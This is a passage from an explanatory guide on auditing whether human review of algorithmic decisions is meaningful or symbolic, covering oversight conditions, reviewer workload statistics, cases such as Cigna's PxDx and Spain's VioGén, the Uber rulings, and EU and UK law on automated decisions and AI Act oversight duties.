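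Oversight is symbolic if the reviewer can't change the outcome, as in that case. It is also symbolic if the reviewer can change outcomes but in practice doesn't improve them. Reviewer B had full authority to change outcomes, but turned 50 errors into 80. An audit that only checks whether a reviewer has an override button will miss cases like this. TechDispatch counts human involvement as meaningful only if it improves the system's decisions, and Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

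*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies related to accountability for language models and found that the literature often calls for human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system. An auditor can start by asking the organisation to specify all three in writing.

### Four conditions for real oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

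- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context. An auditor can look for evidence of each.

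| Condition | Evidence to collect | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The final outcome of every overridden case; a trial override on a dummy case | Managers reverse overrides, or the output has already taken effect |
| Epistemic access | What was on screen; which files the reviewer opened; interviews about how the system fails | Reviewers decide without opening the file |
| Self-control | Shift lengths; time per case; catch rate by hour of the shift | Reviewers speed up and catch less as the shift goes on |
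| Fitting intentions | Targets, bonuses and scorecards; the careers of people who often override | The organisation rewards speed and nothing else |

Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to make a difference a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A working button that would halt a whole production line is a real option, even if nobody wants to press it. The distinction is harder to draw in an office. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category, but TechDispatch reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Testing the software would not have revealed this, so an auditor also needs to interview the advisers.

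Epistemic access requires more than an on-screen explanation. TechDispatch describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the system recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. An auditor could ask reviewers what evidence would have made them override the system in a particular case, and where they would have looked for it.

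A reviewer's lack of self-control can result from the job rather than from any fault of the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The organisation is responsible for the design of that job and could improve it.

Overseers' intentions are hard to observe, but their incentives are usually documented. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. TechDispatch attributes this partly to performance targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. It also cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more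 inclined to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying oversight jobs could encourage better intentions, though this won't help much if the targets stay the same.

Attempts to hold reviewers accountable can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who have to file a report after each override may let a doubtful output through if they don't think they could justify rejecting it. An auditor can compare the number of steps needed to approve a case with the number needed to override one.

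### Checking the workload

Before testing any reviewer, an auditor can calculate whether the job is possible. Someone who reviews 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds per case, or 63 if breaks and meetings take up an hour.

Whether reviewers have enough time per case depends on how long an unhurried review takes. The auditor can measure this by timing experienced reviewers on a random sample of cases with no quota, and checking that they catch most of the errors at that pace. If they need three minutes per case, an eight-hour day has room for 160 cases, so a reviewer who handled 400 in a day gave at least 240 of them less than a full review.

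Seventy-two seconds is plenty of time to read a post and two replies on the moderation site. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each default judgment, so 400 files would take almost 27 hours. Even cases that look alike can need different amounts of time. TechDispatch notes that it takes less time to confirm that a photo shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows a driving offence.

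The average can also mislead. A moderator could average 72 seconds per post by spending six seconds on each of 380 posts and 22 minutes on each of the other 20, so the auditor needs the individual timestamps. Too little time on a post rules out proper review, but enough time doesn't prove that it happened.

### Checking for zero overrides

Some reviewers never override the system. If a share e of its outputs is wrong and a reviewer gets n cases at random, the probability that none contains an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. With 5% of outputs wrong and 100 cases, this is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A reviewer who approved all 100 has almost certainly approved at least one wrong output, and the expected number is five.

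The result depends heavily on the error rate. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and the auditor would need about 300 cases to be 95% sure of including at least one. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3/e cases, where e is the error rate. The auditor should estimate this rate from independent rechecks, because a developer's own test cases may be easier than the real ones. The cases also have to be random. If the system's errors are concentrated in one type of case, a reviewer who handles other types may never see one.

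Good reviewers miss some errors, so a missed error doesn't make a review symbolic. A long run without overrides is more informative. If a fraction e of outputs is wrong, a reviewer who catches a fraction c of the errors and makes no false overrides has a (1 − e × c)ⁿ chance of going n cases without an override. With 5% of outputs wrong, the chance of no overrides in 100 cases is about 5% for a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and 61% for one who catches 10%. Over 400 cases, a single day's work at the pace above, the chances fall to about five in a million and 13%. One day without overrides is therefore strong evidence against a 60% catch rate, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer is catching few errors or not looking.

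### Review times at Cigna

Cigna, a large US health insurer, has the shortest review times of any well-documented case. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records of its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") process. Software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment medically necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors for denial. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

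Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared the claims.

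Cigna (2023) says that the media misrepresented PxDx, a process for paying doctors faster. According to Cigna, PxDx is simple code matching, without AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It applies only after treatment, so nobody is denied care. The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and a doctor whose claim is denied can appeal or resubmit it with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also says that its medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them.

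Some of this matters for judging how much harm PxDx does, but it doesn't answer the complaint about review. The 94% are claims that the software pays without involving a doctor. To tell whether the doctors' review achieves anything, an auditor would need to know how many of the remaining claims the doctors decided to pay. Neither ProPublica's article nor Cigna's reply gives that number, and the reply doesn't give a review time either.

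A low number of appeals wouldn't show that the denials were right, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, partly because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. An independent reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. A real review could therefore reach a different answer, but one case can't show how often it would.

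The doctors' review could have been symbolic even if most of the denials were correct under Cigna's coverage policy. If the code matching is accurate, the software alone identified the claims to deny, and the doctors' signatures added nothing. Muney came close to this in his defence, saying that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that reviewing each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle".

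Patients have sued Cigna. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found no genuine dispute that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that the judge let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they were still taking depositions in August 2026, and the trial was set for November 2027. No court has yet decided whether the 1.2-second reviews were lawful.

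### VioGén and the 95% figure

Police in most of Spain use VioGén, an Interior Ministry system, to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. The auditing organisation Eticas examined it from outside, with a foundation that supports survivors. Its *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) explains that an officer records whether each of 35 risk indicators is present, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels. The level determines the protection the woman gets. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that high scores bring patrols and tracking of the aggressor, with 24-hour surveillance in the most extreme cases, while women with low scores mainly get follow-up calls. In 2021, 87% of active cases were at the two lowest levels.

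Officers can raise the level but not lower it, and they left it unchanged in 95% of cases, according to a study published in 2014. TechDispatch and others cite this figure as a finding of the Eticas audit, but Eticas took it from that study. The ministry never granted Eticas access to the original data. The figure predates the version of the questionnaire that police adopted in 2019, so it may not describe what officers do now.

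It also does not show that officers defer to the software. Officers influence the score when they fill in the form, and one who thinks a woman is in danger may record more indicators as present, which leaves less reason to raise the level afterwards. Officers can also only raise the level, not lower it. This is defensible because a score that is too low is the more dangerous mistake, but it gives officers no causal power over scores that are too high.

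Better evidence of deference comes from a study Eticas cites, in which officers relied more on the automated score when the pandemic increased their workload. A heavier workload wouldn't have made the score more accurate, but the mix of cases may have changed during the pandemic, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

Opinions of the system itself are mixed. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes its performance as reasonable but reports that some officers follow it blindly and that a series of "low risk" cases have ended in homicide. Because so many cases are scored at the lowest levels, some would end in homicide even if the scores were well calibrated. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that the published research is fairly positive, but also reports critics' objection that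 the researchers work on the tool with the government.

More overrides wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. In conclusions reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Eticas warns that without clear instructions on when to intervene, officers can reintroduce bias, and a woman's risk level may depend on who files her case.

### What high agreement can mean

The same agreement rate can come from very different situations. In each row of this table, reviewers accept 950 of 1,000 outputs.

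| Situation | Errors before review | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, perfect reviewer | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Poor system, deferential reviewer | 200 | 25% | 0% | 150 |
| Good system, reviewer who overrides at random | 50 | 5% | 5% | 95 |

To tell symbolic oversight from effective oversight, an auditor needs two figures. The first is the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. The second is the system's real error rate, estimated by having specialists recheck a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answers. In VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of further partner violence, planting false scores in live cases would endanger women, but a second officer could assess old files with the score hidden.

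Outcomes can also help show whether oversight is symbolic. Suppose officers raised the risk level in some cases and left it unchanged in others with the same original score. If new attacks were more common in the cases they raised, the officers probably recognised risks that the software missed. The comparison would understate their skill, because the extra protection should have prevented some attacks.

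Auditors can also check whether the override rate moved when the system changed. If a faulty update doubled the error rate for a month and the override rate stayed the same, the reviewers probably weren't checking much. A drop in overrides while the system stays the same and the workload rises suggests deference or fatigue.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight requirements

When an audit finds that review is symbolic, the obvious response is to demand better review. The policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that the demand can itself do harm. With the supporting points that Sterz and colleagues report, the argument goes roughly like this:

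1. Governments allow risky algorithms on the condition that people stay involved. Green analysed 41 policy documents and found calls to limit fully automated decisions and to preserve human discretion.
2. The condition protects people only if reviewers can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. Research doesn't show that they reliably can. People accept wrong outputs and override correct ones, and remedies such as training or confidence scores have inconsistent effects. Organisations also often adopt an algorithm because they expect it to outperform experts, then ask the same experts to supervise it.
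4. The requirement therefore leaves the mistakes in place, while the presence of a reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable.
5. So organisations should have to show that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on their oversight.

TechDispatch gives another reason to believe the fourth step: organisations may put off testing and repairs because they assume reviewers will catch whatever goes wrong. A reviewer can also be blamed for the system's failures.

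The third step is the easiest to dispute. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators identified a system's errors, and the law students in Los Angeles corrected most of their AI assistant's mistakes. Some designs also divide the work between the person and the system better. In one, the system proposes a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum probability of including the correct one. If the set contains a single answer, the system uses it, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, restricting people's choices this way made the combined decisions more accurate.

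These results show that well-designed review can reduce errors, and therefore probably harm, but not that a law requiring "human review" will produce such review. The students had training, time and quoted evidence. If the law doesn't mention any of these, a reviewer can comply by spending 1.2 seconds and signing. The results are compatible with Green's conclusion because they come from the sort of testing he wants organisations to do first.

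The remaining disagreement is largely about what would happen without the requirement. If an agency would use the algorithm anyway, even a reviewer who catches 10% of the errors may be better than none, provided they rarely override correct outputs. If officials approved the algorithm because they were promised human review, the right comparison is with not using it at all. An auditor can look for evidence of this in the approval documents. Green's description fits if officials knew about a high error rate and accepted it because "a human makes the final decision", but nobody had tested that human.

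### AI agents and the loss of skill

Even real oversight may not last. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly ask for permission. Users get used to approving and stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. To keep up, they rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. The agent also does the work that used to keep users' skills sharp, so they are less able to notice when something unusual goes wrong or to take over.

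The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, writing about industrial operators. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make it worse, because one person now has to use the system while also approving its actions and foreseeing their consequences. People who are new to a task may never acquire the skills.

The evidence for parts of this is decent. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people who had come to rely on an AI system's direct answers later became worse at detecting even obvious errors. But much of the support that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports, or early studies, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of that directly measures how well people supervise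 agents after a year of doing it. Practice can also improve reviewers. Fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's experiments got better with practice, although they were judging single sentences.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people won't adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. A search engine also returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but don't think these will solve the problem, since a tired person may not read them and an explanation can make a wrong action look reasonable. A better interface also can't fix an unmanageable workload.

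The share of permission requests that users approve is as ambiguous as VioGén's 95%. Most requests may be to read a file or run a test, and a careful user would approve nearly all of those. It would be more useful to know how often users approve harmful requests, and whether they take longer to decide on a request to delete a database than on one to open a document.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs to track:

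- Review times fall while approval rates stay the same.
- Reviewers spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones.
- Disagreement with the agent declines over time.
- Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

A decline in disagreement could also mean that the agent has improved, so the auditor has to check the agent's error rate over the same period. To measure reviewers' skill directly, the organisation could have them do a sample of tasks without the agent every few months and compare the results. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such unaided work to preserve expertise. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and limits on which actions need approval.

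They also acknowledge that tracking people this closely is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to rate employees. That would also make the data less informative, because a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait before clicking.

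## What the law requires of human review

Some organisations add a human reviewer for legal reasons. In the EU, people have a right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. That rule may not apply if a person reviews the decision, so courts have had to decide how much a reviewer must do before a decision counts as partly human.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Closing the account of someone who earns a living through the moderation site would probably be significant enough, but taking down one rude comment probably wouldn't.

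A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a reviewer is really involved before the decision is made, it falls outside Article 22, whereas review afterwards is a safeguard for a decision that software made alone. An auditor should find out which of these the organisation is relying on, because the original decision was still automated even if a good team handles appeals.

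Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa have similar default prohibitions, according to Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Of the 19 such policies Green discusses, 12 explicitly include a right to human intervention.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Europe's data protection authorities do not accept that one click by an employee is enough to avoid it. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that their guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also tell organisations to record in their impact assessments how far people are involved and at what stage. An auditor can start with that record, though it describes how the organisation designed the review, not what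 reviewers do.

### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one of them, Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Uber said two members of its risk team then made the final decision, following protocols that required them to examine other facts as well as the software's output.

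Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, and in 2021 a lower court accepted Uber's explanation and found "meaningful human intervention".

The appeal court wanted evidence, and for three of the four drivers it found that Uber hadn't shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". It had several reasons:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions.
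- Uber did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge those employees had, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.
- The team worked remotely in Krakow, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side.
- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver and then decided whether to close the account, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports.

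The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. The interview gave the driver a chance to tell a person something the software didn't have, though it doesn't show that the accusation of fraud was right.

The ruling depended on what Uber could demonstrate, so it doesn't establish that the reviewers in Krakow did nothing. Uber said it had robust processes, including meaningful human review, and pointed out that the case concerned a few British drivers whose accounts it closed between 2018 and 2020. Better records might have settled the matter. If the team had cleared 300 of the 1,000 flagged drivers it examined, Uber could have shown that its reviewers changed outcomes. If the team had cleared none, the court's description would be hard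 to dispute unless the software was almost never wrong.

The Ola case was mainly about what the company had to explain to drivers. Ola's software deducted money from drivers when it classified a ride as invalid, and in 2021 the lower court ordered the company to explain the main criteria it used (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The appeal court also ordered Ola to disclose information about the earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" it used to allocate rides. Both companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court held that secrecy couldn't justify withholding everything, and that drivers were entitled to know which factors the software used and roughly how much each one counted.

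But the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because software can play a crucial part in decisions that a person formally makes. The limit also gives companies a second reason to argue that their reviewers are really involved, since they escape both the prohibition and the duty to explain if the argument succeeds. The EU's AI Act later filled part of the gap with a separate right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems.

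In October 2023, a court imposed a penalty of €584,000 on Uber for failing to comply with the ruling, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the authority's French counterpart. That case concerned temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Because the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all, the fine gives little guidance on how much would have been enough.

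### SCHUFA and the lender who follows the score

Sometimes one company's software produces a score and another company's employee makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender denied a consumer's application for credit on the basis of a SCHUFA score, the consumer asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and demanded that it erase the data. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the consumer could invoke Article 22 only against the lender, which might not know how the score worked.

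In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the fact that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, as the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch explains. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) reads the ruling as applying even when the person responsible has formal and substantive power to decide differently. Whether scoring counts as an automated decision depends on how lenders use the score in practice, so a policy saying that "the loan officer makes the final decision" isn't enough to rule it out.

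The court gave no figure for "strongly". Suppose a bank refuses 196 of 200 applicants with scores below a certain level. Its loan officers may be doing their jobs well, since most of the refusals may be correct, but heavy reliance on a score counts even when the score is accurate. An auditor could learn more from applicants whose files contain a good reason to doubt the score, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. If officers refuse 38 of 40 such applicants, the score effectively determines the decision. SCHUFA and other companies that sell scores would need this kind of information from their customers to know whether Article 22 applies to their own work.

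The ruling did not ban credit scores. The court sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the practice, according to Michalsons, a South African law firm.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The GDPR distinguishes automated decisions from human ones but gives little guidance on how to organise good review. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

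Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify what the deployer should do. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they should enable the people in charge of oversight to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
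- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Most of this list concerns what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. It has less to do with the reviewer's self-control and intentions, which depend more on the shifts and targets the employer sets than on the product.

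Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt policing, migration and border control from this requirement.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

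The duty on automation bias is fairly weak. A provider has to enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, but doesn't have to show that they resist it. A warning on the login screen might make everyone aware of automation bias without helping anyone catch more of the system's errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* adds that because the provider has its own duties on automation bias, it and the deployer may be joint controllers under the GDPR, which would make them share responsibility for the data processing.

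Dividing duties between the provider and the deployer can also leave nobody responsible for whether reviewers can do the job. A provider may assume that reviewers spend three minutes on each case, while the deployer sets a quota that leaves them about one minute. Both companies could still have their paperwork in order. An auditor who has access to both should compare the provider's instructions with the deployer's staffing.

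### When the AI Act's duties start

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
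| Stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in regulated products, such as machinery | – | 2 August 2028 |

The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the December 2027 date for Annex III systems, and the leasing industry federation Leaseurope gives both new dates. The original AI Act already allowed more time for systems in regulated products, and all of its rules were due to apply by 2 August 2027.

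One reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. The Act leaves much of the detail to European standards, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one that includes human oversight. In July 2026, the EU's legislators said that delays in preparing standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance had made the Act more burdensome than expected.

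For now, an auditor can test a system against Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act as preparation, but can't report a breach of them. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, whether or not the AI system is high-risk.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the amended law, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

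The Act also relaxed the general prohibition, so organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A British company therefore has less reason than an EU one to pretend that a person was involved, although a token reviewer could still help it avoid the safeguards.

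*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) shows how hard the new test is to apply by comparing two ways of handling an AI system's uncertain predictions. In selective abstention, the system withholds these predictions and a person decides unaided. In selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. Abstention may provide meaningful involvement in the uncertain cases, but people could rubber-stamp all the others. This weakness could be serious, since more than half of the AI's errors in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study were in sentences where its confidence was high. Friction gives the reviewer more information, but the warning offers no protection if the reviewer ignores it. The Act doesn't make clear whether either design is enough.

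The most detailed official guidance for auditors is the ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The office wants reviewers to have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions. Its suggestions cover most of what an auditor would ask about:

- **Caseload.** Reviewers should have a manageable number of cases and enough time for each. The toolkit gives no figure, so the organisation has to work out its own.
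- **Qualifications.** Reviewers need appropriate qualifications and adequate training.
- **Independence.** Reviewers should be able to influence senior managers, and job descriptions should show the reporting lines.
- **Override logs.** The organisation should record when reviewers override the AI, and why.
- **Testing.** A written plan should state the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable error rate. Senior managers should see the results.

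The organisation should also check the work of any contractor that does the reviewing, and have a way to overturn a reviewer's decisions if that reviewer turns out to be unreliable.

An auditor can use an override log to check whether a reviewer's overrides were justified. Reviewers A and B, from the earlier comparison, would each have 40 entries for 1,000 outputs, and rechecking them would show that most of A's overrides were justified and most of B's were not. But the log wouldn't show how many errors each had missed, because those are among the approvals. The toolkit separately recommends logging review decisions more generally, and an auditor should make sure that these records include approvals.

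The testing plan has a similar gap, because its accuracy targets cover the AI's outputs but not the people checking them. The toolkit comes closest to testing reviewers with its "mystery shopping exercises", which use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. These exercises resemble planting errors in a queue. However, the toolkit lists them among the "options to consider", while it lists caseloads and override logs among the ways to meet the regulator's expectations.

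### What each law asks an organisation to prove

| Duty | Evidence that would support compliance | Must the organisation show that review reduces errors? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Reviewers' authority and competence, what they considered in each case, any contact with the person, and how often they departed from the software | No, but reviewers must have a real influence on the decision |
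| AI Act, Article 14 (provider) | Design documents, instructions, and trials in which users interpret, override and stop the system | Partly. Effective oversight must be possible, but the article sets no minimum catch rate |
| AI Act, Article 26 (deployer) | Names of the people assigned, training records, written authority, staffing levels and logs | No, but it must assign suitable people and support them |
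| UK data protection law | The same evidence as for Article 22, plus the caseload, testing and override records in the regulator's toolkit | No. The toolkit offers a test of reviewers as an option |

The legal test can differ greatly from a test of quality. A court could reasonably find that Reviewer B's involvement is real because B has the authority to override the system and uses it, even though B's review adds errors. B would fail TechDispatch's stricter definition of meaningful oversight, but TechDispatch states that it isn't offering a legal interpretation.

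### Vague duties or flexible ones

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that the AI Act requires a competent, trained person with authority, but nobody explains exactly how to meet or enforce this requirement, or who the person should be. TechDispatch warns more generally that lawmakers who rely on simplistic assumptions about human oversight can leave companies with unclear duties. The Uber case supports these complaints. Two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the same two-person procedure, so a company trying to comply would have had trouble predicting the result.

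The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act loosened a closely related requirement. The original Act obliged companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", whereas the amended version only obliges them to take measures to support it. Legislators argued that a strict obligation would not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and that it placed an extra burden on smaller companies.

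The same argument partly applies to human review. A legal minimum of three minutes per case would waste a moderator's time on obvious spam but be too short for many court files. A minimum override rate would be worse, because reviewers of an accurate system would have to reject correct outputs to reach it. Detailed rules can also be easier to satisfy on paper. Uber had two reviewers, a requirement that they agree, and written protocols, so the drivers might have lost if the law had required only those three things.

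A regulator could let organisations design their own review process and still require them to measure reviewers' catch rates and false override rates under an ordinary workload. This requirement would go further than any of the laws discussed here, and would partly answer Green's objection that oversight rules can make flawed systems look acceptable. Small organisations would find it hardest to meet, because a firm that can test its only reviewer on just 20 planted errors will get a very imprecise catch rate. The regulator would have to accept rougher evidence from such firms, or let them pool their tests with others that use the same system.

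## When participation changes decisions

Oversight checks how a system operates, while participation brings the views of the people the system affects into its design or rules. On the moderation site, a moderator oversees the system by rejecting wrong removals, but even one who catches them all is applying rules that someone else wrote. Users participate when they help decide what counts as harassment.

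User participation in rule-making can work while human review of decisions fails, and vice versa. A site could write an excellent rule with its users, then let moderators approve removals without reading the posts. It could also employ careful moderators to enforce a rule that most users would have rejected. Users, like reviewers, may have no power to change the outcome, for example when the site surveys them about a rule it finalised a month earlier.

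### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale for judging participation comes from urban planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they give to people who normally have little. The examples here apply her ladder to the moderation site.

| Group | Rung | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | 1. Manipulation | The site appoints a user panel so that it can say users support the rules |
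| | 2. Therapy | The site offers users who complain about removals a course on staying calm online |
| Tokenism | 3. Informing | The site announces new rules a week before they start |
| | 4. Consultation | The site surveys users about a draft |
| | 5. Placation | Two users sit on an advisory board, but the site decides |
| Citizen power | 6. Partnership | The site has to negotiate the rules with an elected user council |
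| | 7. Delegated power | Users hold most of the seats on the committee that sets the rules |
| | 8. Citizen control | Users run the moderation themselves |

Arnstein defines participation as redistributing power, so in her view asking for opinions doesn't achieve much by itself. She accepts that consultation can be a legitimate step, but calls it a "sham" if people have no assurance that anyone will consider their views. She also acknowledges that the eight rungs of her ladder of participation are a simplification.

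### Participation-washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", where involving people makes a project look democratic even though it exploits them or leaves the balance of power unchanged. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, the last of which means a long-term partnership. In such a partnership, according to *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), communities help decide whether a model should exist as well as how to build it.

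Much participation as work is unpaid, and people often don't know they are doing it. Drivers who use Google Maps supply data it uses to predict traffic, and people who solve reCAPTCHA puzzles classify photos. *Power to the People?* (2022) holds that people must know they are participating for it to count. By that standard, the moderation site can't describe users as participants just because it trains its model on their abuse reports. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer a way to opt out, and pay people who contribute.

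Consultation can also come too late. Sloane and colleagues note that when cities require workshops before approving a building project, the workshops can become a performance in which experts ignore what people say. An auditor can check the timing by comparing the date of a consultation with the date the organisation signed the contract or started training the model.

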